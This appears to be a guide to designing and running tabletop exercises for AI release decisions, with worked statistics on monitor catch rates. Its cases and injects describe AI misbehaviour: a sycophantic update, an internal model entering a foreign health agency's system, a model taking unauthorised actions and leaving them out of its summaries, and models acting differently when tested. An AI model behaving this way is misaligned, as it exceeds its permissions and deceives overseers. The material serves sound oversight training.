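| Friday 11 September, 14:12 | The agency's security team finds the email in its daily check | A few security staff |
| Tuesday 15 September | The team confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | More of the agency's staff |
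| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | Senior officials |
| Tuesday 22 September | OpenAI and the agency hold their first technical discussion | The agency, in more detail |
| Thursday 24 September | The prime minister announces the incident | The public |

The last column matters most to a designer because it shows the difference between two failures, which a timeline of events alone would hide. Between 12 August and 10 September, OpenAI could have warned the agency, while the agency had no reason to look for a problem. From the early hours of 10 September until the next afternoon, the agency had the warning, but nobody there had seen it.

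Sources also disagree about dates. Information Age dates the access to 19 June and Diario TI to 18 June, but both can be right because it was still 18 June in California. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* gives 18 July, which is probably a mistake because the other accounts, including OpenAI's, put the access in June. A designer who read only that article would have no reason to doubt the date, because the article also describes the email of 10 September as coming nearly eight weeks later, which fits 18 July.

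The designer should mark any gaps that remain in the evidence. For example, the published accounts don't establish whether OpenAI's chief executive knew about the incident when he met the deputy prime minister. The designer can write the scenario as if he knew, but the facilitator shouldn't present that assumption as fact.

### Removing hindsight

People who know how an incident ended tend to find the warning signs obvious. The day OpenAI published its longer account, the software developer Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest mistake appeared to be letting automated evaluations and A/B tests "overrule those vibe checks" (OpenAI's term for its experts' informal testing). He may well be right, and OpenAI also concluded that it had made the wrong call. But neither said how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

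A hypothetical company makes 40 updates, and four have a serious fault. Its testers feel uneasy about three of those four, but also about nine of the 36 sound ones, so only three of the 12 updates that worry them, or 25%, are faulty. That is well above the 10% for updates in general and easily justifies another day of testing, but it doesn't make cancelling the update the obvious choice. Nobody publishes an account of the nine false alarms, so an exercise programme built only from published failures will contain no false alarms.

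Designers can remove hindsight from the file by giving every document an author and a date, then deleting anything the author couldn't have known by that date. The examples below adapt OpenAI's account and include some invented details.

| What people knew afterwards | What the evidence file should contain |
|---|---|
| The update was sycophantic | Two testers' remarks that it felt "a bit different", among eight comments on other subjects |
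| No evaluation tracked sycophancy | A list of the evaluations that staff ran, with no note about what is missing |
| User ratings can favour agreeable answers | A chart showing that users in the A/B test preferred the update |
| Several changes that looked good separately may have caused the problem together | A separate, favourable result for each change |

The file also needs the release rules as they stood at the time of the decision. When OpenAI approved the GPT-4o update, it used its evaluations of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and they didn't directly block a launch. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative. If the file contains the new rule, the players have little left to decide.

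OpenAI's findings in the Medicare case seem to have changed. According to Information Age, OpenAI told the agency in an email on 10 September that a review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. But OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved in a statement relayed by IT-Online at the end of the month. The company may have learned more in the meantime, or used the word differently. Players drafting a notice on 10 September should receive only the earlier finding. After they send the notice, the facilitator can give them the later finding and check whether they wrote "we have found no evidence so far" or promised that the model hadn't accessed credentials.

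A good check is to give the finished file to a colleague who doesn't know the case and ask what she thinks will go wrong. If she names the fault straight away, the documents still contain hindsight. Designers can also write two endings, one where the update is harmful and one where it is fine, and use them with different teams. A team that read the evidence sensibly but delayed a sound update could then defend its decision.

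### Changing the identifying details

Players who recognise the GPT-4o case will remember that OpenAI rolled the update back. Disguising the case prevents this and stops the session from becoming an argument about whether a particular company behaved badly. The facilitator can reveal the source in the debrief.

Designers can change the company, product, country and figures, but they should keep the order of events, who had which evidence, and what made the decision hard. For example, the GPT-4o case could become an update that makes a coding assistant too generous when reviewing users' code. The assistant writes better programs than before and users like it, but it tells them that insecure code is ready to use. Nobody has tested whether it still criticises bad code.

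Changing the product also affects how quickly people notice the problem. ChatGPT users could see flattery in a single conversation, whereas insecure code might run for months before anyone attacked it. If the designer keeps the original timetable, in which staff recognise the problem by Sunday, something visible has to appear by then, such as users mocking the assistant for praising code that doesn't run. For each detail they change, designers should check whether the same people would still get the same evidence at the same time.

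A scenario about an agent reaching outside systems needs very little technical detail. The file can state that an internal model got into part of another organisation's system without permission, name the organisation, and list what staff have confirmed so far. It shouldn't explain how the model got in, because a release authority can decide whom to tell and which approval to reopen without knowing that, and the explanation might help an attacker if somebody forwarded the file.

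### Making the evidence conflict

Three conflicts are enough for most sessions: an outdated test, an approval condition that nobody is responsible for, and a monitoring signal with two plausible explanations. In the disguised case, the approval requires that the assistant catch at least 45 of 50 security flaws planted in sample code and that someone read a sample of its code reviews every week.

| Document | What it seems to show | The problem | How players can resolve it |
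|---|---|---|---|
| Security test report | The assistant caught 46 of the 50 flaws | Evaluators tested the version before the update | Compare the version number with the release notes, then ask the evaluation lead to repeat the test |
| Approval record | A quality team reads 20 reviews a week | The company disbanded the team in March | Phone its former manager, played by the simulation cell, who says that nobody took over the job |
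| Satisfaction chart | Favourable ratings rose from 70% to 78% after the update | Users may like better reviews, or just kinder ones | Ask the monitoring lead whether ratings also rose for code that later failed a security scan |

In OpenAI's account, the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy but no evaluation before deployment checked for it, which is close to the unowned condition. Players can spot such a gap more easily if the exercise's approval record names a team they can try to contact.

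The last column keeps the exercise solvable, as long as the missing facts arrive in time for the group to use them. If the repeat test takes two days and the scenario lasts one, players can only guess. In a solvable exercise, players can work out which condition is in doubt and what would settle it, though they may still reasonably disagree about the decision once they have the facts.

Designers can adjust the difficulty by choosing the result of the repeat test. If the updated assistant catches 30 of the 50 flaws, the condition has clearly failed. If it catches 44, it is one short of the requirement, and the difference from 46 could easily be luck. Players would then have to choose between applying the rule as written and asking for a larger test. A beginners' session should probably use 30.

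Some documents should be accurate, current and complete. If every document has a problem, players will learn to distrust everything, which is no more useful than believing everything. With about seven short documents, three with problems and four without, players can err either by trusting a flawed document or by doubting a sound one. The designer also needs an answer sheet stating what a careful reader could conclude after each inject.

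### Scheduling the injects

Emergency planners often keep injects in a table called a master scenario events list. For each inject, the table lists the time in the session, the time in the story, the sender, the recipient, the message and its purpose. It should also include what the facilitator will do if players ignore the message. If the designer can't state an inject's purpose in one sentence, they should probably cut it.

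The choice of who receives a message deserves as much thought as its content. OpenAI sent its notice to a mailbox that staff checked once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone began to deal with it. A designer can reproduce this by sending an important message to somebody who can't act on it, then timing how long it takes to reach the release authority.

Long incidents also need to be shortened. The Medicare case lasted 97 days from the access to the public announcement, so a two-hour session might stop only at 12 August, 1 September and 10 September. Players then get through a month's delay in a few minutes and hardly feel it, so the facilitator should begin each stop by stating how many days have passed since the company found out.

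The three injects below come from different cases and would suit different sessions. The first belongs to the disguised GPT-4o case:

> At 11:00 on Sunday, the support lead writes to the monitoring lead: "People are posting screenshots of the assistant calling broken code 'excellent'. I've counted 40 since Friday. Our ratings are still higher than last week, though. Is this anything?"

This should bring out the link between a weak signal from users and the outdated security test. Players may find the high ratings reassuring, even though people who receive flattering reviews might well give high ratings. Players respond well if they point out that the security test predates the update, ask the evaluation lead to repeat it today, and tell the release authority which condition is in doubt. If they only draft a reply to the users, the support lead calls back to report that a customer has already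 put insecure code into use.

The Medicare case provides an inject about disclosure:

> At 15:00 on Tuesday, a security analyst writes to the governance lead: "An internal version of the assistant got into part of a foreign health agency's system eight weeks ago. I've found no sign that it opened patient records, but I've only checked half the logs. Our chief executive meets that country's deputy prime minister at 09:00 tomorrow."

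Players will be tempted to finish checking the logs before telling anyone. The inject should make them decide what they already know well enough to report, who will phone the agency, and how they will confirm that someone there has understood. They should also check the legal deadlines and ask whether the approval for internal use still stands. If they email a general address, the simulation cell doesn't answer until the following afternoon. An observer should note whether anyone briefs the chief executive before the meeting.

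The GPT-6.1 Astra case provides a decision about whether to launch:

> Monday, 17:00. From the evaluation lead to the release authority: "The new version finishes more tasks than the current one and gives up less often, but it did worse in two safety tests. In some runs it took actions the user hadn't authorised, then left them out of its summary. We're due to launch it on stage at 10:00 tomorrow."

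Somebody will probably suggest launching the model and monitoring it closely. The inject should show that this is a weaker option than usual here, because customers who rely on the model's summaries may not know that anything has gone wrong and so won't report it. The release authority should ask whether monitoring staff can see the model's actions or only its summaries of them. If someone proposes launching without outside tools, she should ask whether anyone has tested that version. If she refuses the launch, she should say which result would change her mind, because the product lead will ask for a new date in the next inject.

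## Running the session and the debrief

A facilitator can take a group through about three decisions in three hours and still leave time to examine them. The debrief comes last, so it is the easiest part to cut short or lose when play overruns. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes reflection after an exercise as crucial but neglected, because most attention goes to planning and play. In the timetable below, the debrief starts at a fixed time, and the facilitator shortens a round if the session runs late.

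| Time | Activity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:15 | Briefing on the purpose, roles and ground rules | Each player can state their own powers |
| 0:15–0:30 | Players reread the evidence file and their role cards | Nobody is unsure what a document means |
| 0:30–0:55 | Round 1: is the first signal an incident? | First decision card |
| 0:55–1:20 | Round 2: which containment measure? | Second decision card |
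| 1:20–1:30 | Break, while the facilitator adapts the next injects | Injects that fit the decisions so far |
| 1:30–1:55 | Round 3: does the approval still stand? | Third decision card |
| 1:55–2:40 | Debrief | A list of links that players made or missed |
| 2:40–2:55 | Assignment of actions | One to three actions, each with an owner and a deadline |
| 2:55–3:00 | Close | A date for a short follow-up meeting |

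Each round follows the same pattern: two minutes to read out the inject, three for silent writing, three to hear what people wrote, twelve for discussion, and five for the release authority to complete her decision card and read it aloud. If she hasn't decided by the deadline, the default in the scenario takes effect. Players can't edit earlier cards, so that there is a record for the debrief of what they thought at the time.

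### The dry run and the briefing

About a week before the session, the facilitator should run the exercise at full speed with colleagues who won't be playing. One of them should withdraw the coding assistant in the first minute, and another should refuse to decide anything, so that the facilitator can practise responding to both. The technical adviser and the simulation cell should attend too, because their answers have to agree. If the stand-ins need half an hour to read the evidence file, it's too long. The facilitator should also mark which injects to drop if time runs short.

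Some facilitators will need more preparation than this, because an evaluator who knows every test may still struggle to get a quiet colleague to speak. Chambers and colleagues found that the health studies stressed skill in leading small groups as well as knowledge of the subject, and recommended training facilitators well in advance.

The briefing covers a few ground rules. Players have only the powers on their role cards. They begin every message with the word "EXERCISE" so that a forwarded message doesn't set off a real alarm. Anyone can stop play with an agreed phrase if a real incident begins. The facilitator lists objections to the scenario, and the group discusses them in the debrief.

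The National AI Centre also advises facilitators to open by explaining that the purpose is to find gaps in systems and processes, not to assign fault to individuals. The release authority's name still stays on her card, because the group needs to know that the decision was hers to examine her reasoning.

### Getting players to reason from the evidence

The centre's three questions about a vague answer ("Which policy? Who owns it? Where is it recorded?") check whether the rule exists, whether anyone is responsible for it, and whether a colleague could find it at night. If the monitoring lead says monitoring looks fine, the facilitator can likewise ask which products it covers and what would have triggered an alert. If nobody can answer within a minute, the note-taker records a gap and play continues, because longer questioning would feel like a cross-examination and people would say less.

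Before anyone speaks, each player writes down a choice and a rough probability that the release condition has failed. The facilitator collects the slips and reads them out without names. Suppose five players put the chance that the plug-in bypasses the misuse filter at 80%, 75%, 70%, 30% and 20%. The spread is more useful than the 55% average because players with separate packets may know different things. The product lead may have written 80% because nobody has checked the partner's connection, while the evaluation lead may have written 20% because the red team found nothing in chat.

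If the release authority spoke first, her colleagues might never mention these facts. In a group of five, people can often guess who wrote what, so she should also speak last in the discussion. This precaution is based on how people behave around their managers, and no one has shown that it improves release decisions.

**Timing the injects.** *From Paper to Platform* (2024) describes a learning platform for tabletop exercises. The instructor can send an inject, or the platform can release it after a set time or depending on whether a team has reached a milestone. A milestone is a true-or-false condition, such as whether the team has told the release authority. When there are several teams, milestones let each one progress at its own pace.

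A facilitator with one team can often decide when to release injects by listening to the discussion. He can hold back an inject while players are having a useful argument about a test result, and bring it forward if they agree early. If a player asks for a fact that the next inject contains, he should give it to her immediately, because knowing what to ask for is part of the skill. He shouldn't withhold a fact merely because the group is heading towards an answer he dislikes. When the purpose is to test a plan or compare teams, he should keep to the written times and conditions.

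In a training session, the facilitator also has to decide how much to help. *AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025) describes a computer version of the security card game Backdoors and Breaches with an eight-step ladder of hints. The system first waits, then asks the player to explain a choice, then asks narrower questions. It gives the full solution only after the player has met the objectives or the session has ended.

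A human facilitator can use a shorter series of hints. If the group overlooks the untested plug-in, he can wait two minutes, ask why they trust the red team's report, then ask which products it covers. He should point to the word "chat" on the first page only if those questions fail. The note-taker records how many hints the group needed, because making the connection after three hints is weaker evidence of skill than making it unaided.

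An engineer may dispute the scenario by saying, "Our filter would never let that through." The facilitator should ask which record shows this. If a document in the file does, the engineer has found a mistake in the scenario, and the technical adviser can correct it on the spot. If not, the group accepts the inject for now and the objection goes on the list. The objection may still be right, but the engineer may also be dismissing a new report because an old test was reassuring, which is the mistake the exercise is meant to correct.

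Once a round, the facilitator stops the discussion and picks a document that players are relying on. He asks which release condition it concerns, what the document would probably look like if that condition had failed, and what it leaves out. For example, a chart with no alerts from the plug-in doesn't show whether the condition held if monitoring doesn't cover the plug-in. More than one pause per round would turn play into a lesson. If the exercise is meant to test the plan, he should leave the pauses out.

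### The debrief in four steps

The debrief should begin as soon as play ends. Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment in Team Problem-Solving Exercises in Computing Education*, warn that participants often wait days or weeks for feedback based on an assessment, and by then they may have forgotten what they did. The facilitator therefore works from the decision cards and the note-taker's log and leaves formal scores until later.

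1. **What was known (10 minutes).** For each decision, the group works out who had which fact and when it reached the release authority. Players put their packets on the table, often for the first time. They may discover that the evaluation lead knew from the start that the red team had tested only chat, but didn't mention it for forty minutes because nobody asked.
2. **What was decided (5 minutes).** The release authority reads her three cards aloud without defending them. Her colleagues say whether they understood the decisions in the same way. "Restrict the plug-in" may have meant blocking new users to the product lead and switching off code execution to the monitoring lead.
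3. **Which links players made or missed (20 minutes).** The group takes each release condition and asks whether anyone connected the test behind it, the wording of the approval and the monitoring data. For a missed link, they ask who could have made it and what got in the way. For a successful one, they ask whether it depended on luck, such as one player happening to remember a contract.
4. **What they would do differently (10 minutes).** Each player names one change to their own behaviour and one to a document or procedure. "Communicate better" is too vague. "The test summary will list every product that the evaluators didn't test" is something a colleague can check.

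The third step takes longest because a team can miss a link and still get a good outcome. A team that withdrew the whole assistant at the first screenshot would have stopped the attack code without learning that the filter condition had failed. The team might do the same next time in response to a fake screenshot.

The facilitator should let the group give its own account before revealing the answer sheet, and then say which facts players could have obtained during play and which only the designer knew. That way, nobody gets blamed for missing facts they couldn't have found.

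The group then chooses actions from the fourth step. Each action needs an owner in the room who accepts it, or someone who will ask the absent owner by a stated date. Completing three actions is better than assigning fifteen that nobody finishes, and the after-action report can list the remaining ideas. Chambers and colleagues also describe adding a "cold" debrief a few weeks later, once people have had time to reflect. Half an hour should be enough for a release team to revisit its three cards and discuss what it now thinks it missed.

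### What research on debriefs supports

Two meta-analyses, which combine results from many earlier studies, give good reason to hold a debrief. They are Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, and Keiser and Arthur (2021), *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*. This report takes some details about the second meta-analysis's outcomes from QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies.

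| | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Keiser and Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 31 studies with 46 samples | 61 studies with 107 effects |
| Participants | 2,136 units, counting individuals or teams | 915 teams and 3,499 individuals |
| What the studies measured | Performance, including simulator results, hospital records and ratings | Attitudes, knowledge, processes such as teamwork, and task performance |
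| Average effect (d) | 0.67, or 0.54 without three outliers | 0.79 |
| Facilitation | 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without, but very few samples had none | Teams did best when they led their own debriefs |
| Recordings and other records | Electronic aids such as video made little difference | Objective records helped |

The effect size d measures a difference in standard deviations, which describe how much scores vary. If scores follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.67 puts the average debriefed team or person ahead of about 75% of those who had no debrief. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a 25% improvement, which matches the rise from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. It doesn't mean debriefed teams made 25% fewer mistakes.

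The average debrief lasted about 18 minutes, and longer ones were not reliably more effective. The timetable allows 45 minutes because there are three decisions to review. An organiser with less time should drop a round and keep at least 20 minutes for the debrief.

The two analyses seem to differ on facilitators. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had too few debriefs without a facilitator to settle the question, while Keiser and Arthur found that the best approach depended on other features, including whether the debrief was for a team or an individual. A reasonable compromise is for the players to reconstruct events themselves while the facilitator keeps time and asks about links they have overlooked. A lecture on what players did wrong would not meet Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's definition of a debrief, which requires participants to learn actively. The decision cards and log provide the kind of objective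 record that helped in Keiser and Arthur's analysis.

The effect sizes are a poor guide to how much a release team would gain. Most of the research comes from the military and healthcare, where people often practise tasks such as navigating or resuscitating a newborn. They can repeat these tasks soon afterwards, and observers can usually tell whether they have improved. Release decisions are rarer, and the right answer may be unclear for months. The samples in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's analysis also averaged more than three debrief sessions, whereas a release team might have one a year.

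Many of the earlier studies didn't assign participants at random, so some of the difference may have other causes. An evidence summary from ACU, an Australian university, rates a 31-study meta-analysis, apparently Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's, as modest in quality because the underlying studies varied in quality and their results differed widely. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also leave open whether debriefing with one team builds abilities that people can use in another. A release authority would need to carry those abilities over, because the colleagues on call in a real incident may not be the ones she trained with.

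### Language models as writers, assistants and players

Researchers have shown that language models can produce exercise material, help run a session and play roles, but it is much less clear whether people learn more as a result.

In *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain*, Hays and White (2024) asked ChatGPT to moderate an exercise about a phishing attack at a university. ChatGPT set the scene and assigned the roles, and in a small exercise it also suggested improvements afterwards. Hays and White hope models will make practice cheaper and more frequent, since an outside firm typically charges $30,000 to $50,000 for an exercise. They propose "micro-tabletops", in which one engineer might practise weekly on the system she looks after. Their sample outputs show that a model can quickly write a plausible exercise, but don't show that the engineer would get better at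 handling incidents.

The National AI Centre also used AI to help generate concepts for its three workplace scenarios. For release exercises, the safest approach is close to the one in *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026), where a structured specification sets the timeline, tasks and assessment, and a language model writes only selected text, such as descriptions of security alerts. Someone designing a release exercise could likewise fix the facts and the answer sheet first, then have a model draft customer complaints or routine emails.

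Someone must check every draft against the fact sheet, because a model asked for a polished red-team report might add that the testers covered "all integrations", which would remove the gap that players are supposed to find. Real approval records also shouldn't go to an outside service. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* suggests smaller, local models for this reason, though it lists model-written scenarios and injects as future work.

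A model could help by searching the log for when each fact reached the release authority, and the note-taker could check its answer before the debrief. Using a model to judge the quality of players' writing is riskier. Švábenský and colleagues ran two cybersecurity exercises with 81 participants in 24 teams, and asked models to score the emails of the 23 teams that consented. The models used the same three criteria as two instructors: whether the writing was concise and organised, suited its audience, and used correct English.

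On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-4o's typical error was 1.10 points, no better than chance, and GPT-5.2's was 0.71. The two instructors differed from each other by 0.32 points before they agreed on final scores. GPT-4o gave full marks to a team that had sent a shouted order to check a password, but the instructors gave that team zero.

The large improvement between the two models suggests that later ones may do better. But Švábenský and colleagues require a human to review the results, and they tested the models' scoring, not whether the teams learned anything. Deciding whether a player has correctly linked a monitoring alert to a release condition is probably harder than judging an email's grammar, so before relying on a model's scores, a developer would need to compare them with its own observers' scores.

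Models can also play the participants. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a system in which models or people can act as players and moderator. In a simulation of the HAIWIRE card game with one AI player, a full game took less than a minute, compared with twenty minutes or more for a small group of people.

They also ran an invented crisis between two countries 20 times for each combination of leaders. Armed conflict broke out in one run when both leaders were doves, in four when one was a hawk, and in 14 when both were hawks. The hawks' instructions allowed them to start a war, so this mainly shows that the models followed their assigned characters. An organiser can learn little from it about how a real release authority would behave under commercial pressure.

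Simulated players are still useful before the dry run. An organiser could run the coding-assistant scenario 20 times and look for choices the injects don't allow for, such as asking the partner to switch off its own plug-in. Hogan and Brennen report that the moderator sometimes repeated itself or invented plans that players hadn't stated. During a live session, a similar error could give players false information, so a person should approve anything a model writes on behalf of the partner or a regulator.

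Anwar and Liu tested their system on only four graduate students, each playing alone with AI teammates for about an hour. All four scored 3 out of 3 on a quiz afterwards, but they had taken no quiz beforehand and there was no comparison group, so we can't tell whether they learned the answers from the game. The students also rated their willingness to use each version to prepare for a job interview, giving the AI version 4.25 out of 5 and the physical cards 2.25. But they didn't have the cards during the study, and the card game is meant for a group with a human facilitator.

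Playing alone with a model might help a new release manager get used to reading test summaries and approval records. But she can't learn from this that her own monitoring team never sees the partner's plug-in, unless someone has already put that fact into the scenario, so she also needs to practise with the people who hold the evidence.

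## A worked exercise with numbers

This exercise is invented, including the company, the product and every figure about them. It has three rounds with one inject each, and players need only a calculator. The release looks compliant until somebody looks at the test result, the approval and the monitoring data together.

The company runs a chat assistant and wants to replace its current model with a new version. About 200,000 conversations a day are sensitive, meaning the user shows signs of considering suicide or self-harm. A serious failure is a reply that encourages the user to do either, or that doesn't direct a user in immediate danger to help. The release condition allows at most 1 serious failure in 10,000 sensitive conversations, and staff check daily whether it is met.

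| Inject | Evaluation lead knows | Governance lead knows | Monitoring lead knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monday 10 May, 10:00: approve the new version? | 300 test conversations produced no serious failures | The condition, and that the 300 tests are the only evidence filed under it | An automated monitor will scan every sensitive conversation, and people will review its alerts |
| 2. Wednesday 12 May, 09:00: the first full day's count | The test conversations were shorter than many real ones | The condition limits all failures, including those nobody finds | The monitor raised 1,015 alerts, and reviewers confirmed 15 failures |
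| 3. Wednesday, 10:00: a check on the monitor | The monitor caught 30 of 50 failures that the evaluators planted | The approval doesn't explain how to allow for missed failures | Reviewers could check alerts every hour instead of overnight |

The release authority starts with only a one-page summary, which reads "Sensitive conversations: passed, no serious failures".

### Approving on 300 clean tests

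The earlier calculation for a red team's 300 failed attempts works for a test of any size that finds no failures. For n conversations and a failure rate of p, setting (1 − p)^n to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations, and stated it for samples of more than 30.

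With 300 clean conversations, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%, which is 100 times the limit. The model may be much better than that, but the test is too small to show it. A model that failed in 1 of 10,000 conversations would pass this test 97% of the time, and one that failed ten times as often would pass 74% of the time.

The company would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure to support its condition, because 3/30,000 is 1 in 10,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives almost the same number from an exact calculation. A model that only just met the condition would average three failures in 30,000 conversations, so it would fail this larger test 95% of the time. A company that wants to pass with no failures therefore needs a model much safer than its limit requires.

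These figures assume that the test conversations were independent. Suppose the evaluators wrote 30 conversations and made ten variants of each. With a correlation of 0.1 between variants, the 300 conversations are equivalent to about 158 independent ones under Kaur's formula, and the upper bound rises to roughly 2%. Players should also ask what the evaluators counted. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported four bad results among 328 prompts. The model had answered each prompt five times, so readers can't work out how often a single answer was bad.

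Real conversations may also differ from test conversations, and running more of the same tests doesn't solve this. A more realistic method is to take recent conversations with an old model and have the new model write the next reply. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecasts made this way typically differed from the real rate by a factor of 1.5. But Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report one large miss in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast that GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. If the limit had been 1 in 10,000 (10 in 100,000), the model would have been approved on the forecast and then exceeded the limit after release.

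Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In OpenAI's study, GPT-5.2 classified almost all traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. OpenAI deliberately picks conversations likely to go wrong for its mental health tests, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that the resulting error rates don't represent average use. If the fictional company chose its 300 conversations this way, the clean result is more reassuring than the arithmetic suggests.

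A careful release authority wouldn't approve a full launch on this evidence. She could ask the evaluators to replay 30,000 past conversations, which is less than four hours' worth, although somebody would have to check the replies. Or she could release the new version to 5% of users, who would have about 10,000 sensitive conversations a day. With perfect monitoring, three days without a failure would support the condition. If the monitor misses 40% of failures, it would take five days without a detected failure. Nobody has mentioned the monitor's catch rate yet, so a player who asks about it in the first round is doing well.

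If the group delays or limits the launch, the facilitator records why and then asks the players to continue as if the chief executive had approved a full launch that evening.

### Fifteen confirmed failures

> At 09:00 on Wednesday 12 May, the monitoring lead writes to the release authority: "Yesterday was the new version's first full day. We had 200,000 sensitive conversations and 1,015 alerts, and reviewers confirmed 15 serious failures. The limit works out at 20, so are we fine?"

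The limit is 200,000 divided by 10,000, or 20. The product lead will probably say that the company is within it, and might add that only two users complained. But many people never complain, so complaints are a poor guide to a rate. Drug regulators face a similar problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes guidance against using the rate of spontaneous reports to decide how common a side effect is.

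Most alerts are normally false when the event being monitored is rare. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Some players will notice that 1,000 of the 1,015 alerts were false and conclude that the monitor is useless, but it wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the harmless conversations. The false alerts create work for reviewers, but they don't show how many failures the monitor missed.

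The count also depends on what reviewers consider a serious failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) shows that comparisons between models can change with the definition of failure. Even trained reviewers disagree about individual cases, and clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. The release authority should therefore ask how many of the 15 were borderline and how many other borderline cases reviewers rejected.

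When a study reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The same questions apply here. The company watched 200,000 conversations for one day, but no one has told the release authority how well the monitor detects failures. If no player asks about this within ten minutes, the facilitator releases the third inject anyway, and the observer notes that the group needed the prompt.

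### Correcting for what the monitor missed

> Wednesday, 10:00. From the evaluation lead to the release authority: "Yesterday we planted 50 conversations in the monitor's feed, each containing a serious failure we had written ourselves. It caught 30. None of ours are among the 15."

Programmers used the same method in the 1970s, when they planted known bugs in software to see how many the testers would find. If the monitor also catches 60% of real failures, the 15 confirmed cases suggest a total of about 15/0.6, or 25 failures, which is above the limit of 20.

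This simple division works because people have already removed the false alarms. Without human review, the company would need the longer formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true failure rate = (alert rate + s − 1) / (catch rate + s − 1)

Here s is the share of harmless conversations that the monitor correctly leaves alone. If s is 99.5%, the formula also gives about 25 failures. At 99.6% it gives about 360, and at 99.4% the answer is negative. An error of 0.1 percentage points in s changes the estimate by far more than 25 failures, so reviewing 1,015 alerts by hand is worth the trouble.

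The catch rate is uncertain too, because 50 planted cases is a small sample. A standard 95% interval for 30 out of 50 is about 46% to 72%, which gives roughly 21 to 32 failures. The correction would be nearly useless with a weaker monitor, a problem *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also describes. If the monitor had caught only five of the 50, the estimate would be 150 failures, with a range of about 70 to 345.

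The count itself is also noisy, so a player would be wrong to conclude that the condition has certainly failed just because the lowest figure in the range, 21, is above the limit. If the model averaged exactly 20 failures a day and the monitor caught 60% of them, reviewers would confirm 12 on a typical day, but 15 or more on about 23% of days. Allowing only for this noise, the 95% range is about 14 to 41 failures a day. A player who includes both sources of uncertainty, and had no strong opinion about the model beforehand, should put the chance that its average is above the limit at roughly 80%.

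**Planted cases can be too easy.** Evaluators tend to write obvious failures, but OpenAI notes that signs of risk in real conversations can be subtle or spread across many messages. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that the correction gives a wrong estimate when the catch rate comes from cases unlike the real ones. If the monitor catches only 40% of real failures, the estimate rises from 25 to about 38.

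Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's food-ordering agent, which had an automated judge and a pass-or-fail check. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the check flagged nothing. It was designed to react to crashes and a few fixed rules, and nobody had connected it to the judge's quality scores. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but none of them failed the check. Monitoring staff who see no failures at all should therefore find out what can trigger an alert before they try to correct the count, because dividing zero by a catch rate still gives zero.

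Planting more cases is a better use of the reviewers' morning than reading a random sample of the conversations that the monitor didn't flag, though somebody will probably suggest the sample. If the monitor missed ten failures among about 199,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 would have a 95% chance of containing none of them. If the monitor still caught 60% with 200 planted cases, the interval for the catch rate would narrow to about 53–67%.

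### Restrict now, or wait one day

The facilitator gives the release authority until 11:00 to decide whether to leave everything as it is, withdraw the assistant, or choose something in between. Two of the possible decisions are easy to defend.

The first option is to have the older version answer all sensitive conversations from noon, while the new version handles everything else. OpenAI has also moved sensitive conversations to safer models. In the exercise, the older version averaged seven confirmed failures a day last month, or about 12 after the same correction. If the estimates are right, the switch would prevent about 13 serious failures a day. But the older version more often replies with only a crisis line's number, and some users then leave. The governance lead should also confirm that the older version's approval is still valid.

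To justify a return to the new version, the evaluators could replay a full day of 200,000 sensitive conversations through it and send the replies to the monitor and reviewers. If the new version were exactly at the limit, the chance of reviewers confirming six or fewer failures would be below 5%. Six or fewer would therefore be good evidence that it meets the condition, provided the catch rate is about 60%.

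The second defensible decision is to wait one day. Tuesday was the first full day after launch, and many users may have been trying to provoke the new model. If so, the next count could be much lower. Waiting is only defensible if the release authority sets conditions such as these before the discussion ends:

- Reviewers check alerts every hour. If they confirm ten failures on Wednesday, the older version takes over sensitive conversations at once.
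- The evaluation lead plants another 150 cases, including long conversations, by 18:00. If the catch rate changes, the group recalculates the threshold of ten.
- The release authority decides again at 09:00 on Thursday. If nobody can reach her or her deputy, the older version takes over.

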